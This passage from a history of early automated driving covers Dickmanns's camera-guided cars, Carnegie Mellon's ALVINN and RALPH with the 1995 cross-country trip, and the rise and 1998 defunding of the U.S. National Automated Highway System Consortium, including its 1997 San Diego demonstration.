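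No computer small enough for a van could analyze every pixel of every picture. Dickmanns got around this with what he called the 4-D approach, which treats driving as motion through three dimensions of space and one of time. The computer kept a running estimate of a few quantities, such as the car's position in the lane, its heading and the curvature of the road. By 1995 it updated them 25 times a second, in five steps:

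1. From the car's speed and steering, a model of its motion predicts where it will be when the next picture arrives.
2. The geometry of the camera then gives the places in that picture where the lane markings should appear.
3. The computer looks for edges only near those places, and searches farther when the estimate is less certain.
4. It measures how far the actual edges are from the expected ones.
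5. It works out which changes in position, heading and curvature would best account for the errors, and corrects the estimate.

For a single quantity, the correction is

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

where K is a number between 0 and 1, larger when the camera is more trustworthy than the prediction. Suppose a car is 20 centimeters left of center at 36 meters per second, about 80 miles per hour, and points half a degree to the left. In a twenty-fifth of a second it drifts another 1.3 centimeters, so the prediction is 21.3. If the camera measures 23.3 and K is 0.3, the new estimate is 21.9 centimeters. The real system did this for many quantities at once.

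Dickmanns estimated that using predictions to guide the search made image processing 10 to 100 times more efficient. The computer also didn't have to store old images, because its current estimate already contained the information needed from them.

The group used the same cycle to follow other vehicles. At a distance, a simple U shape was enough to represent the back of a car, and the dark area underneath the car was the most distinctive feature. The computer could also estimate distance with one camera by comparing the car's own motion with how objects shifted in the picture, although the estimate took a few moments to settle.

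### From a skidpan to Odense

Dickmanns's web page *Road vehicle guidance* lists an early demonstration his group gave for Daimler-Benz in 1986, on a skidpan, at no more than 36 kilometers per hour (22 mph). Dickmanns recounts in *Contributions to Visual Autonomous Driving* (2021) that senior managers in the car industry did not accept camera-based driving as an official goal of Prometheus, a large European research program, until 1991. That year a van near Turin followed a car at up to 60 kilometers per hour and stopped when the car did. In 1992 the group's own van began driving itself in public traffic. It had a military license plate, so the group needed permission only from a military safety officer, who had watched the work for six years.

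In the autumn of 1994, two Mercedes sedans carried guests through three-lane traffic near Paris at up to 130 kilometers per hour (81 mph). Each car used forward- and rear-facing cameras and about 60 small processors. The computer determined when a lane change was safe, and the safety driver approved it by setting the turn signal. On one run, a car pulled out to pass a bus, and the bus moved into the same lane. The car eased off the throttle and followed the bus until the computer detected that the next lane was free. The car passed after the driver approved another lane change.

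In November 1995, the group took one of these sedans, with newer processors about ten times as powerful, on a long test drive from Munich to a project meeting in Odense, Denmark. Behringer and Maurer (1996) report in *Results on visual road recognition for road vehicle guidance* that the car drove automatically for more than 1,600 kilometers of the round trip. The computer controlled steering, throttle and brakes, and Dickmanns reports that it handled about 95 percent of the distance on which the team tried automatic driving. Five stretches were longer than 100 kilometers, the longest close to 160. Most of the time the car stayed within 20 centimeters of its line, which is at least as good as a typical human driver.

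The safety driver still set the desired speed and asked for lane changes, and he had to watch the traffic behind because the computer used only the forward cameras on this trip. He also took over at construction sites, where German road crews paint temporary yellow lines over the permanent white ones. The two look alike in a black-and-white picture, so the program lost the lane and quit.

On an open stretch in northern Germany, the car reached nearly 180 kilometers per hour (112 mph), and the driver interrupted the automatic control at about that point. Dickmanns suspects he did not trust the range of the cameras, which was about 100 meters. With the braking figures used earlier for the fallen ladder, a car needs about 90 meters to stop from 130 kilometers per hour and about 170 meters from 180. At 180, the car could not have stopped for a stationary object that the cameras had only just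 detected. Some of the same engineers reasonably called the system an intelligent cruise control in *A compact vision system for road vehicle guidance* (Maurer, Behringer and colleagues, 1996).

### ALVINN and RALPH

At Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, Dean Pomerleau instead had a computer learn to steer by example. His program ALVINN was a neural network, a web of simple computing units whose connections change with training. While a person drove, the network received camera images of about 1,000 pixels each and a record of the driver's steering. A procedure called back-propagation adjusted the connections to bring the network's steering closer to the driver's. Pomerleau reports in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that training took less than five minutes and that the method worked on paved and unpaved single-lane roads and on multi-lane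 roads with or without painted lines.

ALVINN learned to follow a road without a programmer specifying what one looks like, and it could use lane markings, the edge of the pavement, a trail of oil spots or ruts in the snow. But a network that had learned one road could fail on the next. With a Time reporter aboard, ALVINN was driving at 55 miles per hour on a Pennsylvania highway when it swung the vehicle across both lanes and then onto the gravel shoulder, and the graduate student Todd Jochem grabbed the wheel. Retraining took about two minutes, in which a car at that speed travels nearly two miles.

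Early in 1995 Pomerleau dropped ALVINN and wrote a new program, RALPH, that did not need this training. His patent *System and method for estimating lateral position* (Pomerleau, 1997), filed in July 1995, describes how it works. The computer takes the part of the picture that shows the road ahead and stretches it into a view from above, so that parallel lines look parallel. It then tries several possible curves. For each, it shifts the rows of the picture sideways by the amount that would straighten that curve, and adds up the brightness in each column.

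If the guessed curve is right, a lane line runs straight down one column. For three rows, each with one white pixel of brightness 10, the column totals might be 0, 0, 30, 0, 0 with the right curve and 0, 10, 10, 10, 0 with a wrong one. The computer adds up the sizes of the differences between neighboring columns, which gives 60 for the right curve and 20 for the wrong one, and picks the curve with the highest score. Anything that runs along the road sharpens the totals, so the method works with ruts and oil stains as well as paint.

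To find the car's position in the lane, the computer compares these totals with a set stored when the car was centered. The sideways shift that best aligns the two sets is the car's distance from the center. If the pavement changes, the computer can make a new set from the top rows of the picture, which show the road farther ahead, and have it ready when the car gets there.

### No Hands Across America

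In July 1995 Pomerleau and Jochem took their RALPH system from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a 1990 Pontiac minivan. They had spent about four months and less than $20,000 on the system. In an account in Crowe's *Back to the Future* (2015), Jochem lists a computer equivalent to an ordinary 486 PC, a color camera, a gyroscope and a GPS receiver used only to measure speed. They had no real sponsor, so they sold T-shirts to help pay for food and hotels.

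The computer steered for 98.2 percent of the way but did nothing else. The researchers handled the throttle and brake, according to the CMU Robotics Institute's *Navlab 5* (2025).

| | Pittsburgh to San Diego, July 1995 | Munich to Odense and back, November 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic distance | 2,797 of 2,849 miles | More than 1,600 km (about 1,000 miles) |
| Automatic share | 98.2 percent | About 95 percent of the distance tried |
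| Steering | Computer | Computer |
| Throttle and brakes | Researchers | Computer, at a speed the driver chose |
| Keeping clear of cars ahead | Researchers | Computer, with the driver ready to step in |

The American trip has the higher percentage partly because the job was easier. The people in the front seats, not RALPH, kept the car's distance from other cars, which had been the harder problem for RCA's engineers in 1960. But the American trip was stronger evidence about cost. Dickmanns's vision system still cost more than the Mercedes it was in, while RALPH ran on the kind of computer that many families had at home.

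### What the cameras could not do

Neither trip tested whether a car could avoid an obstacle like the fallen ladder. RALPH had no obstacle detection. Dickmanns's program searched only for vehicle-shaped objects, and could miss even those when a car cut in close ahead, because the cameras' view was too narrow and the distance estimate took too long to settle. In an earlier experiment, his van had detected and avoided a single obstacle, but only at speeds up to about 40 kilometers per hour and assuming flat ground. Two of his students worked on recognizing moving people and the shapes of moving objects, but the computers were too slow to do this while driving.

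Weather and light were also a problem. Dickmanns writes that the maneuvers near Paris were possible only in favorable conditions. *Toward Autonomous Driving* (1991), the main review of Carnegie Mellon's early work, named perception as a continuing obstacle. RALPH later coped with some night driving, glare and worn markings. But Pomerleau, Kumar and colleagues (1995) still classed images from city driving as challenging in their report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, *Run-Off-Road Collision Avoidance Countermeasures Using IVHS Countermeasures*.

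Dickmanns's van could recognize a side road of unknown width and angle and turn onto it. That is only a small part of crossing a busy intersection, and Dickmanns considered city traffic "not yet amenable to autonomous driving" because the scenes were too complex for the computers available.

The trips were also far too short to show that the cars were safe. A system that steers for 98 percent of a trip can still be thousands of times less reliable than a human driver. According to Pomerleau and colleagues, 1.21 million American crashes in 1992, about 20 percent of all crashes in the national data, involved a single vehicle running off the road. That implies about 6 million crashes in a year when Americans drove roughly 2.25 trillion miles, or about one crash every 370,000 miles. By 1997 Dickmanns's two vehicles had driven themselves for about 6,200 miles, with people on board who took over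 whenever something went wrong.

### The case for starting in mixed traffic

Most of the precursor studies assumed that only equipped cars would use the automated stretches. In one product of those studies, the Federal Highway Administration's *An Hypothesized Evolution of an Automated Highway System* (1996), Jerry Ward considered how automation would reach the public and assumed that unequipped cars would use those stretches too.

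Ward argued that dedicated lanes make the first step too large, because a state would pay for them long before enough cars were equipped to benefit from them. In the meantime, he expected drivers stuck in traffic to be angry at seeing a nearly empty lane. He proposed two tests for any plan: each step should build on the ones before it, and whoever pays for a step should benefit from it at about the same time.

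Ward's plan began with a cruise control that keeps a safe distance and brakes in an emergency. It needs no change to the road, and the first buyer gets the full benefit. The next step was automatic lane keeping, using painted lines, magnets or both. Ward thought either would be cheap enough to put in every freeway lane, so automated cars could share all the lanes with other cars. Drivers could then take both hands off the wheel, and Ward called this the "Mark I" automated highway system.

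Platoons came later in the plan. Equipped cars that happened to be next to each other would close up when the lane was crowded. Ward saw no purpose in this except capacity and doubted that people would like it, so he thought the government might have to subsidize or even require it. He expected cars and roads to become closely integrated eventually on city streets, once automated cars began to use them, which is nearly the reverse of the popular picture of smart highways and ordinary streets.

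Ward acknowledged two weak points. Manufacturers would probably get the blame for every rear-end collision, which might keep them from selling the first product. A driver with nothing to do would stop paying attention and might react slowly or badly in an emergency. Dedicated lanes would not have removed either problem, though barriers would have made emergencies rarer.

The Carnegie Mellon group reached a similar position for different reasons. *AVCS Research at Carnegie Mellon University* describes vehicles that need neither changes to the road nor messages from other vehicles. The group had developed much of this technology for a military program on unmanned ground vehicles, which couldn't rely on magnets in the road. The technology also suited the civilian problem of run-off-road crashes, which happen on every kind of road and killed 14,031 people in 1992, more than 40 percent of that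 year's vehicle occupant deaths.

*Automated Highways And The Free Agent Demonstration* (Thorpe, Jochem and Pomerleau, 1997) describes a public demonstration held that year. It compares 4 million miles of American road with 100,000 miles of limited-access highway. Even if the government equipped all of that highway, it would reach only one mile of road in forty. That ratio somewhat understates the value of equipping highways, since they carry far more traffic per mile than the average road. But a sensor in the car can warn a sleepy driver on any road, including a rural one that no state would ever equip.

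### The reply about capacity

The obvious objection was that such cars would do little to reduce congestion. Thorpe and colleagues' automated cars followed each other at a comfortable gap of 1.5 seconds, the same gap that human drivers kept in the earlier throughput example. At that gap, replacing every driver with a computer adds no capacity in steady traffic, although smoother driving might help a little.

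Shorter gaps would help only once many people had bought automated cars. Suppose automated cars can safely follow one second behind the car ahead, while other cars stay 1.5 seconds behind. With the same speed and car length as before, a lane carries about 2,150 cars an hour if none are automated, about 2,220 if a tenth are, and about 2,530 if half are. Platoons of eight in a dedicated lane would carry 5,740. Thorpe and colleagues put the cost of a new lane in a crowded city at up to $100 million a mile, so the difference mattered a great deal to highway agencies.

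Thorpe and colleagues conceded most of this. They thought platoons made sense in the crowded San Francisco Bay area, where Berkeley's engineers worked and many freeways have three or more lanes in each direction. In western Pennsylvania, few expressways were congested and people cared more about safety. They suggested selling independent cars first, then giving platoons their own lanes in selected places once enough people owned equipped cars.

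The capacity argument correctly identified which system would be more useful to a highway agency, but a forecaster needed to know which system people would build. Ward's first step depended on carmakers and their customers, who could act one car at a time and would pay for safety or comfort, while a platoon lane needed an agency to go first. Someone who fully accepted the capacity argument could therefore still have expected independent cars to come first.

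### How far a forecast should have moved in 1995

The trips should have changed a careful forecast about finding the lane. Planners already knew that cameras could follow a road in good conditions, but the distance was new, and so was RALPH's use of a cheap computer. A forecaster might have given cameras one chance in four of making magnets unnecessary, and thought trips like these three times as likely if cameras were going to succeed as if they weren't. The trips should then have raised that forecaster's estimate to one chance in two. These numbers are only illustrative, but it is hard to choose reasonable ones that leave the forecast unchanged.

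The trips were almost as likely whether or not cars would always need barriers to protect them from obstacles. Even if they would, a minivan could easily have steered itself to San Diego while two researchers watched the road. The reasonable response was to consider a wider range of possibilities and stop treating the protected lane as the only solution.

Growth in computing power was a reason to favor the vehicle somewhat more. Dickmanns counted a ten-thousandfold increase over two decades, or about tenfold every five years. At that rate, the 14 instructions per pixel of a 1993 personal computer would become 1,400 by 2003 and 140,000 by 2013. Nobody in 1995 could be sure that more instructions would be enough to tell a ladder from a paper bag, and later systems relied on machine learning and lidar rather than faster versions of RALPH. Still, a forecaster could expect the car's sensing to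 improve quickly, and had no similar reason to expect barriers to get cheaper.

People who expected the intelligence to be in the car and people who expected it to be in the road gave similar dates for automated driving. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015), Pomerleau recalls that the team was saying in 1995 that fully autonomous driving was 10 to 20 years away, which meant 2005 to 2015. David Cole's estimate for automated lanes was about 2016, only a year later than the end of that range.

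## The National Automated Highway System Consortium, 1994 to 1998

The U.S. government was already paying the National Automated Highway System Consortium to decide what an automated highway should be when the cars from Munich and Pittsburgh made their long trips in 1995. The consortium had seven years to compare designs, choose one and test a prototype, but it never chose one. In its computer models, automation added much capacity only in lanes closed to manually driven cars, and many of the officials who would have had to provide those lanes doubted that they could.

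### Nine members and one design

Rodney Slater, head of the Federal Highway Administration, announced the plan in October 1993. In his speech, which the Transportation Research Board committee reprints, he said that carmakers and road builders had mostly worked apart for a hundred years and that an automated highway would need both. He promised safer and less stressful driving, a cleaner environment, new industries and civilian work for defense contractors.

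In December 1993 the Department of Transportation issued a request for applications that specified in detail who should take part and how they should work together. Two teams applied, one led by GM and the other by the electronics and aerospace company TRW. The department chose GM's team, largely because it had prominent members from a wider range of industries.

The consortium began work in October 1994 with nine core members: GM, Delco Electronics, Hughes Electronics, the aerospace company Lockheed Martin, the engineering firms Bechtel and Parsons Brinckerhoff, Caltrans, Berkeley's PATH program and Carnegie Mellon University. The Berkeley group worked on platoons and the Carnegie Mellon group on independent cars, so from the start the consortium included both sides of the argument about dedicated lanes.

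The department planned to pay an average of about $20 million a year for seven years, or $140 million. The members had to cover at least 20 percent of the total cost, or $35 million. At the average rate, the department would pay only about $60 million before the 1991 act expired in 1997. The rest depended on a law that Congress had not yet written. Federal funds fell short of the plan in two of the first three years.

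For this money, the consortium had to show in public by 1997 that automated driving was technically feasible. It also had to describe several workable designs, select a preferred one with the agreement of the main interested parties, and test and document it by 2002. The 1997 demonstration did not have to show the preferred design, since the consortium would not have chosen one by then.

The department required decisions by consensus. Most major decisions went to a committee with a senior manager from each core member and nine representatives of the associates, a looser group that had grown to more than 125 organizations by 1997. The department, which supervised the program, also had a seat. This arrangement made sense if the main danger was that carmakers and highway agencies would ignore a design they had not helped choose. But consensus makes it hard to eliminate a design that any important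 member still wants.

The department also asked the consortium to build public enthusiasm for automated highways through a newsletter, workshops and press work, so the consortium had to promote them while also assessing whether they were a good idea.

### What the computer models showed

The consortium reported its main results in June 1997. For traffic, it estimated the most cars that one lane could carry in an hour:

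| Kind of traffic | Cars per lane per hour | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Human drivers (an assumption) | 2,200 | 1 |
| Separate automated cars in a dedicated lane | 1,500 to 5,000 | 0.7 to 2.3 times |
| Platoons in a dedicated lane | 2,300 to 11,000 | 1 to 5 times |
| Automated cars in mixed traffic | Little gain | About the same |

The ranges are wide because the analysts varied the speed, the spacing and how closely the cars cooperated. At the bottom of the range, a lane of automated cars traveling separately carries fewer vehicles than a lane of human drivers, as in the earlier example with 60-meter gaps. The top figure for platoons requires very short gaps. The earlier formula gives about 10,900 cars an hour for platoons of 20 cars traveling 2 meters apart at 30 meters per second, with 60 meters between platoons.

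The models covered only cars and other light vehicles, and assumed that all vehicles entered at one end of the road and left at the other. Trucks brake more slowly than cars and take up more of the lane. The Transportation Research Board committee notes that large combination trucks made up more than 15 percent of traffic on rural Interstates. Cars that enter or leave partway along the road force others to open gaps. The consortium was still working on trucks and intermediate ramps when the committee reviewed it.

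The safety models simulated emergencies, such as the first car in a line braking as hard as it could. At the same speed and distance, automated cars that exchanged messages did much better than human drivers. In one analysis, a separate but highly cooperative automated car was several times less likely than a manually driven one to hit the car ahead. Among the automated designs, separate cars collided less often than cars in platoons at most levels of traffic, but platoons had fewer high-speed collisions. Considering both the frequency and speed of collisions, the consortium concluded that platoons were the safest way to carry more than 3,500 cars an hour.

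It may seem odd that driving closer together could be safer. Suppose a car's brakes fail completely just as the car ahead begins to slow at a meters per second squared. If the gap is g meters and the car ahead is still moving at the moment of impact, then

difference in speed at impact = √(2 × a × g)

If the car ahead brakes at 8 meters per second squared and the car behind does not slow down, a gap of 1 meter leads to an impact at a relative speed of 4 meters per second, or 9 miles per hour. A gap of 6.5 meters leads to an impact at 23 miles per hour, and a gap of 30 meters to one at 49. In a platoon, the cars touch before a large difference in speed can develop. A longer gap gives a backup brake or an alert driver more time to act, so collisions are less frequent but more severe.

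The argument is sound, but it covers only the first bump between two cars. Both cars then have to stay in their lane at 65 miles per hour with several more cars right behind them. The analysts could vary only a few assumptions, so the figure of 3,500 cars an hour was preliminary and a weak basis for choosing a national design.

### Traffic at the exits

A fact sheet from the Berkeley group, California PATH's *Vehicle Platooning and Automated Highways*, makes a rough correction for ramps. It starts with about 5,700 cars an hour, the figure for platoons of eight at 6.5-meter gaps, and subtracts 25 percent for maneuvering near entrances and exits. That leaves about 4,300, slightly more than twice the 2,000 it assumes for human drivers. The 25 percent is an assumed allowance, but 4,300 is still more useful to a highway planner than 11,000.

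Cars leaving an automated highway still have to fit on ordinary streets. A street lane with a green light half the time carries roughly 900 cars an hour. If one platoon lane delivered 4,300 cars an hour to a downtown, the city would need almost five street lanes to absorb them. The Transportation Research Board came to see this as a serious problem, because automated highways could bring far more traffic into a congested city but could not distribute it over streets that were already full.

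Marcia Lowe, a researcher at the Worldwatch Institute in Washington, had made the same objection before the consortium existed. In *A Technology Joy Ride* (Lowe, 1993), a newspaper article that appeared four weeks after Slater's speech, she predicted that the streets at the exits would be "more jammed than ever". She thought this might lead governments to build still more roads, and that fuel use and smog might increase. In *Road to nowhere*, she also questioned whether anyone should want highways to carry more cars, and asked what would happen to people who could afford only an ordinary car or none.

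Lowe was also suspicious of the program's backers. She wrote that almost all information about smart highways came from universities that wanted research money or companies that wanted to sell equipment, and that nearly 40 percent of the members of the government's official advisory group came from industries outside transportation. She would have put smart buses, transit fare cards and traffic signals that favor buses at the center of the program. *Smart Car 54, Where Are You?* (Lowe, 1993), published that December, calls the effort a "billion dollar boondoggle" in its subtitle.

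Lowe's figures were less reliable than her argument about exits. She wrote that most federal funding had gone to the automated highway, but the department planned to give it about a tenth of its research and development money in the field. She also argued that moving less than 1 percent of car travel to public transit would save as many lives by 2000 as experts expected smart cars and highways to save, which was 1,000. With about 40,000 road deaths a year, a 1 percent shift might save up to 400 lives annually, so the comparison works if the 1,000 is a total over several years. But transit carried only a percent or two of American travel, so that shift would have required a very large expansion of transit.

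Supporters answered some of these criticisms. Dick Bishop, who managed the program at the Federal Highway Administration, told Government Technology magazine that new roads were expensive to build. The consortium estimated that cars in platoons would use up to 25 percent less fuel per mile because cars close together meet less air resistance. California PATH based savings of that size on wind-tunnel tests with gaps of about half a car length, and expected only moderate savings at 6.5 meters. Even with the full 25 percent saving, total fuel use would rise if people drove more than a third farther. The consortium did not report an estimate of total fuel use, which was Lowe's concern.

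On urban sprawl, the consortium reported that experts at a two-day workshop had concluded automated highways would have minimal impact on land use. The Transportation Research Board committee found no such conclusion in the workshop's draft report. It also thought the consortium was far too optimistic in claiming that liability and environmental problems would be much like those of ordinary highways. More generally, the committee found that the consortium tended to emphasize results that favored early deployment and play down the others.

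### Interstate 15, August 1997

The consortium held its demonstration from August 7 to 10, 1997, on 7.6 miles of carpool lanes on Interstate 15, north of San Diego. Concrete barriers separate these lanes from the rest of the freeway, and the organizers kept other traffic out. Crews had buried thousands of magnets in the lanes and set up radio equipment alongside. The Auto Channel's *NAHSC* (1997), a press release from the first day, reports that more than 500 guests attended the opening ceremony. Senator Barbara Boxer rode in an automated Buick on a half-mile side track at up to 35 miles per hour. ScienceBlog (1997) quotes her as saying she felt as if she were "at the Indy 500".

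On the main course, the consortium and its guests presented seven scenarios. The Berkeley group ran eight Buick LeSabres as a platoon. The cars steered by magnets 4 feet apart and stayed within about three inches of the lane's center. Each car measured the gap ahead by radar. It received the speed and acceleration of the lead car and of the car ahead by radio, 50 times a second. According to California PATH, the cars held their 6.5-meter gaps to within 10 centimeters while cruising and 20 centimeters while speeding up or slowing down.

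During the run, the second car sent the leader a request to leave. It and the car behind it dropped back, and the second car moved into the next lane. The others closed up, and after about a mile the second car rejoined at the tail. These were Varaiya's maneuvers, performed by real cars at highway speed. This was a considerable achievement, but easier than merging on a working highway. Interstate 15's carpool lanes have no ramps between the two ends, so the whole platoon started from a standstill and stopped together.

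The cars could also respond to faults. If the radio failed, for example, some cars would increase their gaps to as much as 15 meters. If the steering or brakes failed, the computer would prompt the driver to take over. It is hard to rely on the driver in a platoon, because a car at 65 miles per hour covers 6.5 meters in less than a quarter of a second, and a person takes about a second to react.

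Carnegie Mellon called its vehicles free agents, meaning each could drive independently in ordinary traffic. It brought two automated Pontiac sedans, two automated city buses and a partly automated minivan. Pomerleau's RALPH program steered them by camera, even though California marked many lanes with raised dots instead of painted lines. The two sedans carried a new Delco radar that could detect objects up to 150 meters ahead and measure their distance and direction.

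Thorpe and colleagues describe one sedan's trip step by step:

1. The driver lets the car drift toward the edge of the lane, hears a warning and steers back.
2. The driver switches on automatic control, and the car speeds up to 55 miles per hour and passes slower vehicles.
3. A laser scanner detects the minivan coming up fast from behind, and the car moves to the right lane once its sensors find enough room there.
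4. The radar detects an orange construction barrel, and the car steers around it. It also sends the barrel's location by radio to the sedan and buses behind, which change lanes before their own sensors have picked it up.
5. Obstacles block the lane completely, and the car brakes to a stop.

The team simulated both the order to speed up, which on a real automated highway might come from a traffic center, and the traffic in the next lane that forced the car to stop at the end. The free agents could stay on the road without messages from other vehicles, but they used such messages to avoid the barrel, so this was partly a demonstration of cooperative automation.

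Avoiding the barrel was progress over the 1995 trip to San Diego. But the engineers knew the barrel would be there, so they did not have to solve the harder problem of the ladder and the paper bag.

Ohio State's cars followed radar-reflecting tape, which was ordinary lane-marking tape with a layer of slotted aluminum foil inside. The slots sent back a strong echo at a shallow angle, so the radar that measured the distance to the car ahead could also find the lane several meters in front of the bumper. The team put tape on four miles of the course, and two cars used it along with cameras to steer and pass each other. The tape might be a cheap way to equip a road, since highway crews already lay lane-marking tape and would not need to drill holes for magnets.

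Toyota started with a car whose driver did all the driving but received warnings about obstacles, lane departures and vehicles in the blind spot. It then added cruise control that kept a safe distance, and finally combined these functions so that two cars drove themselves. Unlike Berkeley's platoon, these stages were products a carmaker could sell one at a time. The sequence closely resembled the plan Ward had proposed the year before.

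Among the other participants, Honda showed cars that used both cameras and magnets, and the truck supplier Eaton Vorad showed a heavy truck with radar warnings and cruise control. Lockheed Martin ran a vehicle to check the magnets' accuracy. Any agency with magnets in its roads would have to inspect them too.

| Scenario | What it used on Interstate 15 | What another road would need |
|---|---|---|
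| Berkeley's platoon | Magnets and a lane free of other traffic | Magnets, barriers, entry checks and separate ramps |
| Carnegie Mellon's free agents | Lane markings and other visible features | No special equipment |
| Ohio State's tape | Radar-reflective strips | New tape |
| Toyota's gradual automation | Ordinary highway markings | No special equipment |

All four used the same protected lanes. This was a fair test for the platoon, which was designed for such lanes. Carnegie Mellon and Toyota were demonstrating technology meant for ordinary traffic, and the barriers kept that traffic out, which removed much of the difficulty.

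### What a closed demonstration could prove

Ferlis writes that more than 20 automated vehicles ran flawlessly for four days. This shows that the equipment worked together at highway speed. Nobody had shown that in public before with eight cars so close together. Passengers generally liked the ride, which also weakened the objection that people would never tolerate a computer driving a few meters from the next car.

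The demonstration provides very little evidence about accident rates. Thorpe and colleagues count 4,468 automated miles for the demonstration and its trial runs, and 3,511 for dress rehearsals. Both figures equal the number of vehicle runs times 7.6 miles, so they include stretches that people drove by hand. Even at face value, they total only about 8,000 miles, while American drivers had about one crash every 370,000 miles. If the automated cars had crashed once every 2,700 miles on average, more than a hundred times as often, they would still have had about one chance in twenty of covering 8,000 miles without a crash.

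The rehearsals made the event safer but less informative. Engineers could fix every problem that this road and script produced, while a commercial system has to handle roads and events its designers never saw. The Transportation Research Board committee considered the demonstration more a display of the technology than a test of it, although it urged the department to study the data from the thousands of miles of preparation.

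The demonstration also could not show whether the intelligence belonged in the road or the car. Every design worked, but engineers had removed most of the conditions under which one might have failed. Barriers kept out the traffic that would have challenged the free agents. The platoon did not have to handle ramps or trucks, and the demonstration did not test whether a platoon system could get funding.

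The event took a lot of the consortium's time and about 15 percent of its total spending over three years. The committee concluded that this left less capacity for studying the social and institutional problems that highway officials kept raising.

### Who would build the lanes?

The consortium estimated that a dedicated lane would cost about as much as a carpool lane, though costs would vary widely by site. The lane would also need its own ramps, but the consortium argued that the total cost could still be reasonable because a lane that carries twice the traffic replaces two ordinary lanes. That depends on enough people having bought equipped cars and on the lane carrying close to the modeled amount of traffic.

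Many state and local officials told the consortium that lanes reserved for automated cars would be expensive and politically difficult, especially if existing highways needed large changes. Converting an ordinary lane before enough drivers had automated cars would have made congestion worse.

Officials inside the consortium also saw the difficulties. At an international workshop in San Diego, which opened the day after the demonstration closed, Hamed Benouar of Caltrans listed unresolved questions. According to Bishop's notes in *First International Workshop on Vehicle-Highway Automation* (1997), these included who would pay, how much the system would cost, and how to time road upgrades to match car sales. Caltrans was the core member that ran highways, and it had helped found PATH eleven years earlier, so if it did not know how to begin, other states were unlikely to know.

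Carmakers, their suppliers and insurers doubted that anyone had studied liability well enough to justify quick deployment. Most car accident lawsuits were between drivers, but a crash on an automated highway might be the fault of whoever designed or ran the system.

The obvious alternative was to let automated cars share lanes with other traffic, which would spare the states the cost of new lanes. *Mixed Traffic and Automated Highways* (Thorpe 1997) explains that Carnegie Mellon devoted much of its work in the consortium to finding out whether this was feasible. But the consortium's models showed little or no gain in capacity or safety from automated cars in mixed traffic, and the promise of more capacity was the main reason for the program.

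The consortium should have dropped mixed traffic according to its own analysis, but it kept the option open because state officials and other interested groups objected to dedicated lanes. The Transportation Research Board committee saw this as a conflict between the consortium's roles as evaluator and promoter. The consortium could not easily report that few agencies wanted to build the design with the best results, because it needed those agencies' support as a promoter.

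Berkeley's platoons and Carnegie Mellon's free agents each suited some parts of the country, and the consortium's mission allowed for regional differences. But a specification has to list the sensors carmakers must install, and if every car needed the ones for mixed traffic, equipping the road would save much less.

By September 1996, people outside the consortium were starting to question whether automated highways were worth having at all. At a workshop in Minneapolis, the consortium asked participants to compare designs so that it could narrow the list, but they preferred to discuss that broader question. They were also more interested in partial automation than in the plan for full automation.

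### The department changes its mind

The Department of Transportation came to a similar view within months. In late 1996, while the consortium was still planning the demonstration, the department began to doubt that it could specify a fully automated system so early. It drew up a new program, the Intelligent Vehicle Initiative, to encourage devices that warn drivers or briefly take control to prevent a crash. In the spring of 1997 it told the consortium about the change, and the administration's proposal for the next transportation law did not specifically provide for continuing the consortium's funding.

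The department had therefore turned away from the automated highway before the demonstration on Interstate 15, and the demonstration's success could not save the program. Some people in the field apparently still expected it to continue. Laser Focus World's *Cars drive themselves at automated highway demo* reported that a complete prototype would follow in 2002.

The consortium tried to adapt, and by the summer of 1997 it had postponed choosing a preferred design and was proposing smaller uses of automation. Buses could drive themselves around maintenance yards and pull up precisely at the curb, and snowplows could follow markers under the snow. A driver in the lead truck could guide a convoy, and automated vehicles could move containers around ports.

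In most of these proposals, a single organization would own both the vehicles and the place where they ran, which avoids much of the problem with dedicated lanes. A transit agency that puts magnets in its bus yard can equip its buses the same week, without waiting for thousands of drivers to buy compatible cars.

A test track in Nevada had already shown that this could work. Thorpe and colleagues report that automated trucks at the WesTrack site, which were used to wear out samples of asphalt, had driven more than 800,000 kilometers around a 2.9-kilometer oval by following a buried cable. That was about sixty times as far as the San Diego vehicles had gone in the demonstration and rehearsals, but with only a handful of trucks on one closed loop. The system had two cables, two sets of sensors and no computer in the most critical part of the control. The road still needed attention, because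 the trucks followed small errors in the cable's position so closely that they wore grooves in the pavement, and their weight slowly pulled the cable along until it snapped.

The consortium ended despite these smaller projects. The 1991 act had expired, and Congress had extended it only temporarily, which left the department short of research money. In December 1997 the department announced that it would withdraw all financial support as of September 30, 1998, citing the shortage and its new priorities.

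### The review committee's verdict

In June 1997 the department had asked the Transportation Research Board to review the program. According to Menzies in *Review of National Automated Highway System Research Program*, the board appointed 15 experts. The department announced the end of funding while they were still working, so their 1998 report did not cause the decision, but they agreed with it for three reasons.

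They considered seven years too short to select a national design because the technical, social and institutional problems were too large, and an engineering consortium could not resolve political questions about public money and land use. They also thought the consortium could not objectively evaluate automated highways while it was responsible for promoting them. They found that consensus decisions, a fixed membership and budgets divided in advance made it hard for the consortium to respond when funds fell, the department's priorities changed or the consortium's own research suggested a different course.

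Only the schedule bears on the technology, and the Transportation Research Board committee did not conclude that automated highways were impossible. Its members disagreed about whether full automation would eventually bring large benefits. They recommended more long-term research on how vehicles could communicate with each other and with the road. They also criticized the department for not asking, during the precursor studies, whether anyone could realistically choose a single system so quickly.

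The finding about conflicting roles is the best supported, because the committee could compare the consortium's claims with its own workshop reports. It is harder to judge how much the consensus rule mattered. A consortium with a strong director could have chosen dedicated lanes in 1996 and stayed on schedule. But the states would still have had to build the lanes, and a quicker procedure would probably have produced a specification that nobody used.

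Thorpe and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon disagreed, writing that the program had been on schedule and within budget, and that politics and funding priorities had changed. They thought the new emphasis on warning devices would raise useful research questions, but that warnings alone would achieve only limited results. They believed the country would still need more automation to reduce both crashes and congestion.

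Others were more optimistic. At the San Diego workshop, Tom Lambert of Houston's transit agency said the demonstration had far exceeded his expectations and that people should discuss uses that already worked rather than full deployment in 15 years. Job Klijnhout, a Dutch official, expected that other ways of managing traffic would soon reach their limits and that automated highways would then be necessary. Bishop said a designated lane for full automation might open by 2005, a date he would not have given before the demonstration.

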